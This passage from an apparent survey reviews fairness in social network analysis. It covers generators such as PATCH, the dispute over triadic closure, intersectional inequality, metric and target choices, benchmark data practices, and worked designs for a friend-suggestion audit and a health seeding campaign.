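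Other methods build balance into the search for communities. *Recovering Fairness Directly from Modularity* (2025) defines a separate network for the protected group and seeks a division with low modularity on it, which leads to balanced communities. *MOUFLON* (2025) extends modularity-based fair detection to more than two groups.

In *FairNet*, Mazzoni, Failla and Rossetti apply the same ideal to each person's friends. Their marginalization score is −1 when all of a person's friends are from other groups, 0 when the mix of groups among her friends matches the network's, and 1 when all her friends are from her own group. In the earlier example with a 20% minority, a minority member whose friends are 60% minority would score 0.71, and a majority member whose friends are 90% majority would score 0.38. Only the minority member would count as marginalized at their example threshold of 0.7.

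One of their two algorithms adds ties to reduce these scores. The other fills in missing group labels with whatever values make the fewest people count as marginalized. This second algorithm makes a data set look fairer without changing any ties, so researchers shouldn't use it to prepare data for a fairness test.

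## Generators with more social mechanisms, 2019 to 2026

The growth models of 2015 to 2018 produce networks with few triangles. Later generators add triadic closure, a second attribute or group conversations. Two teams reached opposite conclusions about whether triadic closure makes a homophilic network more segregated.

### The dispute over triadic closure

Asikainen and colleagues, in *Cumulative effects of triadic closure and homophily in social networks*, found that closure amplifies homophily. Their model keeps the numbers of people and ties fixed and rewires the network:

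1. Pick a person at random.
2. With probability c, propose a friend of a friend. Otherwise propose anyone.
3. If the two belong to the same group, the tie forms with probability s. If not, it forms with probability 1 − s.
4. If the tie forms, she drops one of her existing ties at random.

Take two equal groups and s = 0.7. Without closure, 70% of ties end up within groups. With c = 0.5, the model's equations settle at 75%. At that point a friend of a friend belongs to the same group with probability 0.75² + 0.25² = 0.625, compared with 0.5 for a random person, so 56.25% of all proposals are within a group. The share of new ties within groups is then

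0.5625 × 0.7/(0.5625 × 0.7 + 0.4375 × 0.3) = 0.75.

In *On the Effect of Triadic Closure on Network Segregation*, Abebe, Immorlica and colleagues changed one assumption, so that friends of friends become friends with probability one half, whatever their groups. With the same s and c, the share of ties within groups settles at 61%, below the 70% without closure. Half of the new ties come from a homophilic choice among everyone, and the other half come from friends of friends, who are only slightly more likely than chance to be from the same group.

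The two teams disagree about whether people still prefer their own group when they choose among friends of friends. Abebe and colleagues argue that closure should mean only the effect of having a mutual friend, and that any group preference beyond that is extra homophily. That definition is reasonable, but how people behave is a separate question. Bachmann and colleagues cite evidence that homophily weakens but doesn't disappear as people get closer in the network. In the example, people prefer their own group by 2.3 to 1 when they choose among everyone. Closure would have no effect on segregation if that preference fell to about 1.7 to 1 among friends of friends. A weakened preference could be above or below that level, so closure could either increase or reduce segregation.

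The answer also depends on which ties closure replaces. In the invented network with a 20% minority, a tie to a random friend of a friend mixes the groups a little, but a tie to a random person would mix them more. Abebe and colleagues proved both results for large networks in which the chance of a tie depends only on whether two people share a group.

They also studied a growth model by Jackson and Rogers, in which each newcomer picks some contacts directly and finds others among those contacts' contacts. Suppose there are two groups and a newcomer picks eight contacts directly, six of them from her own group. The long-run share of cross-group ties is then 25%. If she instead picks four contacts directly, three of them from her own group, and finds four more through them, three of these through contacts from her own group, the share rises to 33%. Closure raises the share here, even though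 the number of ties stays the same, because it replaces some of the homophilic choices.

The team fitted this model to citations among more than 1.5 million papers from 2015 to 2020, with research fields as the groups, and estimated that closure accounts for 3–5% of the mixing between fields. This effect is small, and citations between fields are weak evidence about friendships between people of different races.

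The two models also differ in how long the effects of an intervention last. In the Jackson–Rogers model, the effect of a temporary push towards mixed ties fades as newcomers go back to forming ties as before. In Asikainen and colleagues' model, the same settings can lead to more than one stable network. With c = 0.9 and s between 0.56 and 0.70, one of two equal groups becomes a tightly connected core and the other a periphery that links mainly to it. Which group becomes the core depends on chance or the starting network. A researcher who generates test networks this way needs to try several starting points, but averaging the outcomes could hide a large disadvantage that falls on a different group each time.

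### PATCH

Bachmann and colleagues combined preferential attachment, triadic closure and homophily in a growth model called PATCH. It starts from m people who all know each other, and then each newcomer joins as follows:

1. She belongs to the minority with probability f and to the majority otherwise.
2. She forms her first tie with someone from the whole network.
3. For each of her other m − 1 ties, she chooses among friends of friends with probability τ and from the whole network otherwise.

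She can choose at random (U), by homophily (H), or by preferential attachment and homophily together (PAH). PAH uses the weights of the homophilic Barabási–Albert model, and H uses the same weights without the candidate's degree. The team tested four variants:

| Variant | Choice from the whole network | Choice among friends of friends |
|---|---|---|
| (H, U) | Group | Random |
| (H, H) | Group | Group |
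| (PAH, U) | Popularity and group | Random |
| (PAH, PAH) | Popularity and group | Popularity and group |

For each setting, they grew 100 networks of 5,000 people, with a 20% minority and three ties per newcomer. They measured segregation with the external-internal index and inequality in people's number of ties with the Gini coefficient. They also measured the chance that a random minority member has more ties than a random majority member, which is 50% when neither group is ahead.

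Homophily had the strongest effect on segregation and on the gap between the groups. At h = 0.75 the majority was ahead, and when h was below 0.5 the minority was. Preferential attachment had the strongest effect on the Gini coefficient. The effect of closure depended on how people chose among friends of friends:

| As closure increases | Random choice among friends of friends | Same rule as for the whole network |
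|---|---|---|
| Segregation | Moves towards the level expected by chance | Stays the same under homophily; cross-group ties decline under heterophily |
| Gini coefficient | Mostly rises in (H, U), falls in (PAH, U) | Mostly rises |
| Chance that a minority member is ahead | Moves towards 50% | No consistent effect |

Closure raises the Gini coefficient because it favours popular people, but it favours them less than preferential attachment does. The coefficient therefore falls when random closure replaces a choice based on popularity.

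The results for random choice agree with Abebe and colleagues. Surprisingly, closure did not amplify segregation in (H, H) or (PAH, PAH), although Asikainen and colleagues argue that it should. The size of the pool may explain this. In Asikainen and colleagues' model, someone who rejects a friend of a friend forms no tie and can wait for another proposal, whereas in PATCH they must choose from whoever is available, which may be only a few people.

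Suppose h = 0.75 and 27% of minority newcomers' friends of friends belong to the minority. A minority newcomer who chooses by group from the whole network picks someone from her own group 43% of the time. Choosing from an unlimited pool of friends of friends would raise this to 53%, but with a pool of three it is 42%, because often none of the three is from the minority. If small pools are the reason amplification disappears, it should return when newcomers form many ties and the pools are larger. Bachmann and colleagues report that their results held for other numbers of ties, which counts against this explanation unless those numbers were also small.

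Under heterophily, most ties cross between groups, so a person's friends of friends are mostly members of her own group.

The measure of which group is ahead uses ranks, so it could miss a glass ceiling. If the top 1% contained no minority members and the groups were otherwise alike, the chance that a random minority member outranks a random majority member would still be 49.4%. The paper is also inconsistent about preferential attachment, which narrows the gap between groups according to the results, has no effect on it according to the summary table, and widens it according to the discussion. Karimi and colleagues' growth equations suggest that it slightly widens the gap in average degree. At h = 0.8, a 20% minority gets about 16% of tie ends with preferential attachment and 17% without it.

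### Fitting PATCH to fifty years of science

Bachmann and colleagues then asked which variant best explains the position of women in three networks: co-authorship in physics, citations between physics papers, and co-authorship in computer science. They split the data by decade, starting with the 1970s, and inferred gender from names. In the citation network, they assigned each paper the gender of its first author.

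The usual way to fit a model is to find the settings under which the observed data are most probable. For PATCH nobody can calculate that probability, so the team used a likelihood-free method, approximate Bayesian computation, which relies on simulation instead:

1. Draw values of h and τ at random between 0 and 1.
2. Grow a network of 500 people with the real network's share of women and, where possible, its average degree.
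3. Compare it with the real network on five statistics: the external-internal index, the chance that a woman is ahead of a man, the Gini coefficients of women and of men, and clustering (how often a person's contacts know each other).
4. Keep the values that come closest, draw new ones near them, and repeat.

After seven rounds, 1,000 pairs of values remain, and their spread shows how uncertain the estimates are. The variant (PAH, PAH) came closest for every network and decade, mostly with mild gender homophily and moderate closure. Bachmann and colleagues conclude that popularity and gender also influence choices among friends of friends.

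The evidence for popularity is better than the evidence for gender. None of the four variants has people choosing among friends of friends by popularity alone. Real networks are more unequal than those PATCH can generate, because the strength of its preferential attachment is fixed. A variant with more choice by popularity therefore comes closer on the two Gini coefficients, whether or not gender matters. In tests on synthetic networks with known settings, the method identified most variants correctly but confused some of them when homophily was neutral, and the real networks are fairly close to neutral. The fit therefore does not settle the dispute over closure.

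Clustering in co-author networks is also an unreliable sign of closure. A paper by five people creates ten ties and ten triangles, even if nobody introduced anyone. Growing teams can therefore raise clustering, and the estimate of τ, even if people's habits stay the same. The citation data avoid this problem, but a citation isn't a social tie.

PATCH reproduced the segregation, the clustering and the gap between women and men well, but not the Gini coefficients. The team adds that PATCH matched the ratio of the women's coefficient to the men's, a ratio they hadn't used in the fit. But they had used both coefficients, so the ratio isn't an independent check.

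### Two attributes at once

All of these generators sort people by one attribute. *Intersectional inequalities in social networks* (Martin-Gutierrez, Cartier van Dissel and Karimi, 2024) presents a model with several. The title refers to Crenshaw's idea of intersectionality, that the disadvantage of Black women, for example, isn't simply the sum of the disadvantages of Black people and women.

The model fixes the share of people with each combination of attributes. It then considers every ordered pair of people once. The first person judges the second on each attribute separately, and the tie forms only if every judgment is favourable. The probability of a tie is therefore a product,

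H = h¹ × h² × …,

with one factor for each attribute. The ties have a direction, and a person's in-degree stands for her social capital.

An invented workplace of 100 people shows what correlation between attributes can do. Women are 40% of the staff and people born abroad are also 40%, but only 2% are women born abroad. On each attribute, a judgment is favourable with probability 0.8 if the two people match and 0.2 if they don't. A tie therefore forms with probability 0.64 if they match on both attributes, 0.16 if they match on one, and 0.04 if they match on neither. A woman born abroad can expect

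2 × 0.64 + 76 × 0.16 + 22 × 0.04 = 14.3

incoming ties. The other groups do much better:

| Group | Share of staff | Expected incoming ties |
|---|---|---|
| Women born abroad | 2% | 14.3 |
| Women born locally | 38% | 29.7 |
| Men born abroad | 38% | 29.7 |
| Men born locally | 22% | 26.3 |
| All women | 40% | 28.9 |
| All men | 60% | 28.4 |

The averages by birthplace are the same as those by gender, with 28.9 for people born abroad and 28.4 for people born locally. A fairness test on either attribute alone would show the minority slightly ahead, even though women born abroad have half as many incoming ties as most of their colleagues.

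If the attributes were independent, women would receive 22.5 incoming ties and men 28.7 under the same preferences, so the disadvantage would be visible in either attribute. Martin-Gutierrez and colleagues proved that without correlation, larger groups always rank ahead under homophily and smaller ones under heterophily, so reversals like the one in the table occur only when attributes are correlated.

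When two attributes are correlated, segregation by one can also produce segregation by the other. If pupils choose friends by language and most speakers of a language live in the same district, friendships will be segregated by district even if nobody considers district when choosing friends. *Friendship segregation and class composition in schools* calls this consolidation and sets out to test it on 42 combinations of pupils' attributes.

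To test the model, Martin-Gutierrez and colleagues used friendship nominations from AddHealth, a survey of American high schools, with grade, race and gender as attributes. They estimated the preferences from the data and predicted each group's advantage,

δ = P(member has the higher in-degree) − P(member has the lower in-degree),

where the comparison is between a random member of the group and a random outsider. For groups defined by one attribute, the predictions explained 92% of the variance in the real values.

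Some of this agreement is built in, because the team estimated the preferences from the same friendships that make up the in-degrees. The 92% also concerns single attributes, not the combinations the model was designed for. The predicted advantages were about one and a half times the real ones, which the paper calls a slight overestimate.

The team suspects that triadic closure, which the model lacks, reduces the real gaps. The difference could also come from the model's assumption that in-degrees within a group vary only by chance. Popularity in schools probably varies more than that, so the groups would overlap more and δ would be smaller. A spread one and a half times as wide would account for roughly the whole difference.

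The school data show why combinations of race and gender matter. Black pupils had the lowest standing by race and boys had the lowest by gender, yet Black boys were slightly ahead on average in the 8th and 12th grades.

### Conversations of more than two people

H3, the generator that Laber and colleagues used to study access to information, builds conversations instead of pairwise ties. Mathematicians call such a network a hypergraph. The construction takes three steps:

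1. Give each person a group and a hidden activity level, drawn from a distribution that can differ between groups.
2. For each conversation size, decide how many conversations will contain no minority members, one, two and so on.
3. Fill each conversation by drawing the required number of people from each group, with probability proportional to their activity.

With a 20% minority and no preference among members for their own group, 1,000 three-person conversations would include 512 with only majority members, 384 with one minority member, 96 with two and 8 with three. A researcher makes the network homophilic by increasing the number of single-group conversations and reducing the number of mixed ones.

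The composition of the conversations in H3 matches the chosen numbers exactly, but each person's number of conversations matches only on average. H3 draws each conversation independently, so nobody meets new people through old contacts, and popular people don't become more popular over time. It suits experiments on how mixing affects the spread of news, but not studies of how the mixing came about.

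### Generators learned from data and language models

Researchers can train a neural network on a real social network to generate similar social networks, instead of writing a rule. Fairness-aware versions change the training, for example by giving more weight to errors on the smaller group.

In Karimi and Oliveira's test networks with a 5% minority and h = 0.8, ties between two minority members make up about 0.3% of all ties. A generator could get all of these ties wrong and still reproduce more than 99% of the network's ties correctly. Its degree distribution and clustering would probably look fine too. Anyone using such a generator for fairness tests should therefore compare the number of ties of each pair type with the number in the original network, both overall and for the combinations of attributes that matter.

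Language models can also produce networks by choosing ties for simulated people. *Network formation and dynamics among multi-LLMs* tests whether the models' choices show triadic closure by comparing their preference for people with many mutual friends to random choice. Each of its ten simulations starts with 50 people in two equal clusters, where two people have a tie with probability 0.5 if they share a cluster and 0.1 if they don't.

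Equal clusters can't show what happens to a minority, and unequal clusters give very different results. The table gives the expected number of mutual friends a person has with a stranger when the clusters have 25 and 25 people or 40 and 10, with the same probabilities in both cases.

| Person choosing | Stranger from her own cluster | Stranger from the other cluster |
|---|---|---|
| Either cluster, 25 and 25 | 6.0 | 2.4 |
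| Majority, 40 and 10 | 9.6 | 2.4 |
| Minority, 40 and 10 | 2.4 | 2.4 |

A language model that favours mutual friends will mostly connect people within their own clusters when the clusters are equally sized. If one group is a minority of ten, the same preference still connects majority members to each other but gives minority members no reason to choose one another. Most of the strangers they could choose belong to the majority, so most of their new ties would be with the majority. A language model that closes triangles realistically in a network of equal clusters could therefore still misrepresent a minority. Testing for this would require unequal groups and real networks for comparison.

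### What a good fit proves

A close match between a synthetic and a real network shows that the generator's mechanisms could have produced the real one, but other mechanisms might have done so too. Asikainen and colleagues fitted their model to a snapshot of American political blogs, which was not enough to determine how strongly the blogs preferred their own side. To explain the observed links, the preference would have to be about 10 to 1 if closure played no part, but only 2 to 1 if all links came from closure.

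For some uses, such as checking whether PageRank under-represents a minority, a network's ties need to be realistic but how they formed makes little difference. Predicting what a new friend recommender would do, however, depends heavily on how ties form.

Suppose two equal groups have 75% of their ties within groups, and half of all proposals come from friends of friends. Asikainen and colleagues' version produces this network with s = 0.7, and Abebe and colleagues' version produces it with s = 0.875. A platform then starts suggesting friends of friends, which raises the proportion of such proposals to 80%. The share of ties within groups rises to 83% if people apply the same preference to the suggestions, but falls to 59% if they ignore group when choosing among friends of friends.

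Dated ties would help tell the two apart, because a researcher could list the friends of friends each person had at a given moment and see which of them the person chose. Even then, the person may have preferred someone because of a shared class or workplace that the data don't record. A platform could get a more direct answer by randomly varying which friends of friends it suggests and counting how often people accept those from each group.

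## How researchers choose among metrics, data and generators

Researchers usually test a new fair algorithm on the data and metrics of the papers they compare it with, as is common in all research on fair machine learning. Fabris and colleagues found nine data sets that were each used in at least ten articles, including the payment records behind the Credit network. Simson, Fabris and Kern (2024), in *Lazy Data Practices Harm Fairness Research*, examined 280 experiments on 36 tables of personal records. None of the tables recorded religion. Only three recorded disability or health, and no experiment used those attributes. For 47 of the experiments, Simson and colleagues couldn't make an educated guess at which attribute the researchers had treated as sensitive.

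### Reuse in graph research

Of eight recent papers that propose fair methods for graphs, all use at least three of the six standard data sets, at least seven use Pokec, and at least six report both the statistical parity gap and the equal opportunity gap. The papers are not a random sample, so they give only a rough picture of common practice. They are *Unbiased GNN Learning via Fairness-Aware Subgraph Diffusion* (2025), *Learning Fair Graph Representations with Multi-view Information Bottleneck* (2025), *FairGSE* (2025), *Subgraph Filtering for Fair Graph Neural Networks* (2026), *Mitigating topology biases in Graph Diffusion via Counterfactual Intervention*, *FairProp*, and the 2026 papers by Pérez-Peralta and colleagues and by Zhu and colleagues.

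These papers give only brief reasons for their choice of data sets. *Learning Fair Graph Representations with Multi-view Information Bottleneck* and Zhu and colleagues describe theirs as widely used. *Unbiased GNN Learning via Fairness-Aware Subgraph Diffusion* uses the same data splits as an earlier paper to make the comparison fair. *Mitigating topology biases in Graph Diffusion via Counterfactual Intervention* comes closest to basing its choice on the data themselves, arguing that Pokec suits the study of bias in how social ties form.

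Convention can also lead researchers to use sensitive attributes with no social meaning. For link prediction, *FairProp* uses three networks of scientific papers. Following what it cites as the standard convention, it numbers the topics and splits the papers into two groups by whether their topic's number is odd or even. No one is disadvantaged by an odd topic number, so a fair result shows only that the method can balance two arbitrary groups. The survey *Fairness in Augmented Graph Learning* (2025) reports that researchers also use a paper's category or number of ties as a stand-in for a sensitive attribute.

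Researchers also reuse settings and generators from earlier work. *Fair Influence Maximization in Hypergraphs* (2026) takes two of its sets of spreading parameters from previous studies. In *Promoting Fairness in Information Access within Social Networks* (2025), Liu, Zehmakan and colleagues chose a generator because earlier studies often used it. They ran it only with a 30% minority and a homophily of 0.7, so these runs can't show whether a result depends on either number.

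Reuse has one good justification, which is that it lets readers compare methods, but the comparisons are often poor. *A Living Leaderboard for Graph Machine Learning* (Ritzert, 2026) collected 27,723 results from 885 papers on graph learning in general. For one popular data set, 45% of the results tables included scores for rival methods drastically lower than those already published. A new method can look like an improvement simply because its rivals were badly tuned.

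### Matching the metric to the harm and the output

A better way to choose a metric is to start with how the algorithm could harm the people involved, and then check its output.

| Output | Harm | Suitable measure |
|---|---|---|
| A label for each person | Qualified people are turned down | Equal opportunity gap |
| A label for each person | One group gets fewer benefits, and the recorded labels reflect past discrimination | Statistical parity gap |
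| One ranking for everyone | A group is missing near the top | Its share of the ranking at each depth |
| A separate list for each user | A group is hidden from outsiders | Exposure by pair type |
| A spread of information | A group never hears the news | Smallest fraction reached, or utility gap |
| A spread of information | A group hears too late | Difference in arrival times |

A metric designed for one kind of output can miss harm in another. Mattos and colleagues argue, for example, that dyadic parity can miss harm in ranked lists.

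Even a suitable metric may cover only some of the people affected. The equal opportunity gap leaves out everyone whose true label is negative. If a model predicts "will default on a payment" for nearly everyone, the gap is small, but many reliable borrowers lose access to credit. *FairGSE* therefore also reports the false positive rate.

### Three targets for one set of suggestions

Measures of visibility and exposure also need a target distribution. Suppose a platform has 800 majority and 200 minority users, and the minority has 16% of all tie ends, roughly the share the homophilic Barabási–Albert model gives at h = 0.8. The platform shows each user ten suggestions, 10,000 in total.

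| Target | Places for the minority | Appearances per minority member | Appearances per majority member |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal shares | 5,000 | 25 | 6.25 |
| Population shares | 2,000 | 10 | 10 |
| Shares of existing ties | 1,600 | 8 | 10.5 |

An algorithm that gives the minority 1,800 places improves on the existing network but falls somewhat short of the minority's population share and far short of an equal share.

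With equal shares, users see as much of a small group as of a large one, which might suit a feed of political views where the aim is for every side to be heard. Rahman and colleagues' user-level measure has this target. But equal shares can greatly favour individual members of a small group. *FairRARI* (2026), which presents a method for fair PageRank, uses a network in which one group has 57 of the 6,927 nodes. Equal shares would give the average member of that group 120 times the PageRank of the average member of the other group. The target also depends on how researchers draw the groups. If they split the majority in two, the minority's fair share drops from a half to a third.

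Population shares are the natural default because they treat every person alike. Potka and colleagues aim for roughly this target, but in their results CrossWalk, a random-walk method designed for fairness, overshot it by giving a 15% minority more than half of the top places on a Facebook network. One objection is that people may differ in need or relevance. If a disease is twice as common in the minority, a proportional share of health advice is too small. It can also be unclear which population to use, since a group's share of registered users may differ from its share of active ones.

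Under the third target, shares of existing ties, the algorithm is responsible only for bias that it adds. This target is also the least disruptive, because the suggestions resemble the friendships people already have. Oldenburg and colleagues call it a design choice, not a universally correct definition of fairness. The objection is that it makes past exclusion the standard of fairness. If auditors recalculate the target every year, a slow decline in a group's share is also hard to notice, because each year's shortfall lowers the next year's target.

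It is usually best to report a group's share of the population together with its share of existing ties. An algorithm that gives the group less than either share worsens its disadvantage, while one that gives it a share between the two reduces an existing disadvantage. For a directed ranking, even the starting point can be uncertain. *FairRARI* reports that left-leaning political blogs have 25% of PageRank, whereas Tsioutsiouliklis and colleagues reported 33% for what appears to be the same network.

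### The case for synthetic networks

Real networks with group labels are scarce, so a method may do well on all of them and still fail on a kind of network it hasn't been tested on. Researchers can use a generator to create the kinds of networks that are missing.

In *Structural Bias Beyond Homophily*, Marey, Perez and colleagues (2026) matched a generator to three real networks (political blogs, Facebook friendships and co-authors). They then varied group size and homophily over a 32-by-32 grid, producing 1,024 synthetic networks for each real one. Features measured on each network, such as how central each group was and how mixed people's neighbourhoods were, explained over 90% of the variance in the fairness of three ordinary recommenders. Assortativity alone, the usual measure of homophily, accounted for 81–97% of that.

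They also report that other features still mattered after they controlled for assortativity, and conclude that homophily isn't enough to explain unfairness. That may be right, but the grid is weak evidence for it. Only group size and the homophily setting vary within each set of networks, so once assortativity is fixed, most of the remaining variation is in group size. The apparent effects of the other features could therefore come from the minority's size.

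The choice of generator also affects what "homophily" means. In Marey and colleagues' version, a newcomer gives each existing person a weight equal to their number of ties (their degree), plus a bonus of e^β − 1 if the two belong to the same group. At β = 2 the bonus is 6.4, so among candidates with 5 ties, one from the newcomer's group is 2.3 times as likely to be chosen as one from another group. Among candidates with 100 ties, the ratio is only 1.06. In the homophilic Barabási–Albert model, the ratio is the same at every degree, so a finding about strong homophily in one model may not hold in the other.

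### The case for real networks

A generator includes only the mechanisms its designers thought of, while real networks are also shaped by other factors, such as families, school timetables, and people who joined for one event and never came back. *Opinion Dynamics* (2025), an overview of models of how opinions spread, recommends using real data to check whether algorithms work on large networks and in conditions messier than the theory assumes.

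Potka and colleagues direct their objection to synthetic data at Ferrara and colleagues' recommender study, where it applies, but also at the two studies by Fabbri and colleagues, which used real networks. Potka and colleagues' own test starts with real networks, from sources such as Facebook and emails at a research institution, but they then simulated 30 rounds of suggestions using the same rule as Ferrara and colleagues, so no real user made any of the choices.

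Real networks can also be irrelevant to fairness. *Unveiling the Impact of Local Homophily on GNN Fairness* (2024) argues that many fairness benchmarks have no sensitive attribute or raise no question of fairness, and selects new ones that cover a range of homophily. For example, earlier studies had used a set of student networks to predict gender, but this paper uses them to predict the student's major, with gender as the sensitive attribute. *Disentangling, Amplifying, and Debiasing* (2024) measures how much of the bias in each standard data set lies in people's features and how much in their ties. This suggests another basis for choosing data, since a method that corrects ties needs data where the ties are a real source of bias.

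### Why many studies use both

Researchers can use synthetic networks to show that a condition causes a change within a model, for example that a minority loses visibility when only the majority's homophily rises. This doesn't tell them how often the condition occurs in practice. If they find that an algorithm treats a group badly in a real network, they know the problem exists in at least that network, but not which feature of the network causes it.

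Real and synthetic networks are most useful when researchers connect them. Researchers can estimate a generator's settings from a real network, check that the algorithm behaves similarly on both, and then change one setting at a time. If the algorithm behaves differently on the real network, the generator lacks a feature that affects the algorithm, and its predictions for other settings are doubtful. *Testing Individual Fairness in Graph Neural Networks* (2025), a research plan, combines real and synthetic data for a different reason. It chooses the German and Credit data sets because they are common in fairness research, acknowledges that their constructed ties add little information, and adds Qian and colleagues' generator to compensate.

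### Published advice

Dong and colleagues end their benchmark with a guide for practitioners, which covers the choice of method rather than the choice of metric or data:

- If low group gaps matter most, and accuracy and speed matter less, use Fairwalk or CrossWalk.
- To balance accuracy and group fairness, use FairVGNN, EDITS, FairEdit or NIFTY.
- To do reasonably well on several group metrics at once, use FairGNN.
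- For individual fairness, use the method built for the definition you want, or GUIDE for a more general improvement.

Two of the methods the guide recommends, EDITS and FairEdit, are impractical for large networks. Both ran out of memory on all four of the benchmark's networks with more than 30,000 people.

Later studies make it harder to recommend a specific method. *Benchmarking Fairness-aware Graph Neural Networks in Knowledge Graphs* tested eight methods with four types of graph neural network and three rules for when to stop training. The type of neural network and the stopping rule also strongly affected the results. Methods that alter the data before training often improved fairness, while those that alter the training itself tended to improve accuracy.

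That benchmark also includes three new networks of notable people, built from public databases, which show a sharper conflict between accuracy and fairness than the older data. In the largest, Wikidata, much of this conflict arises because the label, whether someone is a politician, is true of 77% of the labelled men and 21% of the labelled women. A classifier that made no mistakes would therefore have a parity gap of 56 percentage points.

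Marey and colleagues recommend finding the source of the bias first and then choosing a method that addresses it. In their synthetic friendship networks, CrossWalk was one of the two fairest methods by statistical parity and equal opportunity, but Potka and colleagues criticise it for giving a minority too much visibility on Facebook. Both can be right, because a method that suggests more links between groups can close the gap between same-group and cross-group pairs while giving the minority more than its share of the top ranks. Whether CrossWalk is a good choice for fairness therefore depends on the metric and the target.

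Work from 2026 also suggests two checks. Researchers can add a second fairness metric when a method directly optimizes the first, as Oldenburg and colleagues did. They can also use the statistical tests Ferrara proposed to find the smallest gap detectable for a group of a given size. If a gap of 5 points would matter but the data can only detect gaps of at least 15, researchers should report the result as inconclusive.

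### Design 1: an audit of friend suggestions

Suppose a platform wants to know whether its friend suggestions hide older users from younger ones. An outside team could design an audit with public data as follows.

| Element | Choice | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Metric | Older users' share of exposure on younger users' lists of ten, and the reverse | An overall share would miss older users being shown only to each other |
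| Second metric | Share of older users who appear on nobody's list | A few popular members can account for a group's whole exposure |
| Target | Population shares, with existing ties for comparison | Separates bias the algorithm adds from bias it inherits |
| Real data | Full Pokec network, with users over 31 as the minority | Ages come from users' own profiles |
| Generator | PATCH, with 5,000 people and ten ties per newcomer | Suggestions based on mutual friends need realistic triangles |
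| Parameter range | Minority of 5, 10, 20 or 30%; h from 0.4 to 0.9 in steps of 0.1; closure τ of 0, 0.4 or 0.8 | Covers Pokec, with a minority of 18.8% and h of about 0.85 |
| Baseline without the network | Suggestions from profiles alone, leaving out age; random strangers in the synthetic networks | Shows how much of the gap comes from the ties |
| Runs | 32 networks per setting; five random splits of Pokec | Explained below |

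When τ is above 0, the team should run PATCH both with and without group preference among friends of friends, because researchers disagree about which is realistic. That makes 120 settings and 3,840 networks.

The number of runs depends on the precision the team needs. Suppose a pilot shows that the exposure share has a standard deviation of about 2 points across networks. If two recommenders run on separate sets of n networks, the standard error of the difference between them is 2√(2/n) points, which is 0.5 for n = 32. Running both on the same networks usually makes the comparison more precise. Published studies often use fewer runs. Dong and colleagues and Oldenburg and colleagues used three, and Marey and colleagues averaged over five splits.

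If a younger Pokec user's list of ten matched population shares, it would include nearly two users over 31. But if 8% of ties link the two age groups and older users have half as many friends as younger ones, only about 4.5% of a younger user's friends are over 31, so matching existing ties would put about one older user on every two lists.

Suppose the audit finds 3% with the platform's algorithm and 12% with the profile-only baseline. The algorithm is then making age segregation worse, since 3% is below the 4.5% in the existing network. Profiles alone would lead to some separation, because people of different ages list different interests, but most of the shortfall from 18.8% appears only when the algorithm uses ties. The team should then repeat the test, including as candidates the 30% of users who gave no age, to check that leaving them out didn't produce the result.

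### Design 2: a health campaign choosing seeds

A health service can train 50 of a school's 1,000 pupils as "seeds" who pass on advice. Even if each group gets seeds in proportion to its size, one group can end up much worse informed.

*Decoupling Procedural and Outcome Fairness in Seed Allocation for Influence Maximization* (Du, Meng and colleagues, 2026) separates the gap in access (who becomes a seed) from the gap in outcomes (who benefits). In its smallest example, group A is three people who all know each other, and group B is a pair of friends and one person with no ties. Each seed brings one unit of benefit to herself and to each friend. With one seed per group, the average benefit is 1 in A and at most 2/3 in B. Adding the isolated person as a second seed in B closes the gap in outcomes, but B then has twice as many seeds as A.

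For larger networks, they derive the expected outcome gap between two equal groups when seeds are random and both groups have the same seed rate:

gap = γ(m − 1)(p_A − p_B)π,

where γ is the benefit from each friend who is a seed, m is the size of each group, p_A and p_B are the chances of a tie within each group, and π is the share of people who are seeds. Take two groups of 500, with p_A = 0.06, p_B = 0.02, a 0.005 chance of a tie between groups, and 5% of pupils as seeds. If becoming a seed is worth 1 and γ is 0.3, the average benefit is 0.54 in A and 0.24 in B. To make the benefits equal, B would need 37 of the 50 seeds. Both groups would then average about 0.32, and the total benefit would fall by 19%.

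The result depends on how the advice works. The formula counts every friend who is a seed, which suits habits that people pick up through repeated encouragement. If what matters is the fraction of a person's friends who are seeds, Du and colleagues show that equal seed rates give nearly equal expected outcomes, except for people with no friends. For a fact that a pupil needs to hear only once, an independent cascade is more realistic. A campaign about such a fact could use this design:

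- Metric: the smallest fraction reached in any group, with the utility gap and the access gap reported alongside. Mutual fairness shows whether individual cascades leave a group out.
- Target: equal reach for every group, unless one group is at higher risk and should have more.
- Real data: friendships from AddHealth, with race as the sensitive attribute. The survey covers many schools, so the team can treat each school as a separate case.
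- Generator: a stochastic block model, in which the chance of a tie depends only on the two people's groups. It gives direct control over how well connected each group is. Because it has few hubs or triangles, the team should repeat some settings with PATCH.
- Parameter range: a minority of 3, 10, 20 or 50%; eight friends per majority member and two, four, six or eight per minority member; p of 0.05, 0.1 or 0.3; and seeds for 1% or 5% of pupils.
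- Baseline without the network: seeds drawn at random within each group, in proportion to its size.
- Runs: 30 networks for each combination of group size and number of friends, and 1,000 cascades for each set of seeds.

The 3% minority is included because larger groups may hide the problem. *Efficient Approximation Algorithms for Fair Influence Maximization under Maximin Constraint* (2025) found that a standard algorithm with no fairness goal also served the worst-off group well when groups were balanced, but tended to overlook minorities of about 3%. The groups should come from the survey, not from the ties. *Scalable Fair Influence Blocking Maximization via Approximately Monotonic Submodular Optimization* (2026), on choosing people to counter a harmful message, uses detected communities as its groups. A school couldn't tell from these whether the campaign had missed its Black pupils.

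The block model needs only 480 networks, because changing p or the number of seeds doesn't require new ones. If the fraction of a group that hears the news varies by 15 points between cascades, the average over 1,000 cascades is accurate to within about half a point. Du and colleagues used only five or ten networks per set of tests, but they fixed one set before evaluating any method on it. The school's team should do the same, so that nobody can choose settings to favour a particular method.

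Asking every pupil to name their friends takes time and raises privacy concerns. The school can skip this survey if the baseline, choosing seeds at random within each group, reaches almost as many pupils as choosing them from the map and leaves no group further behind.
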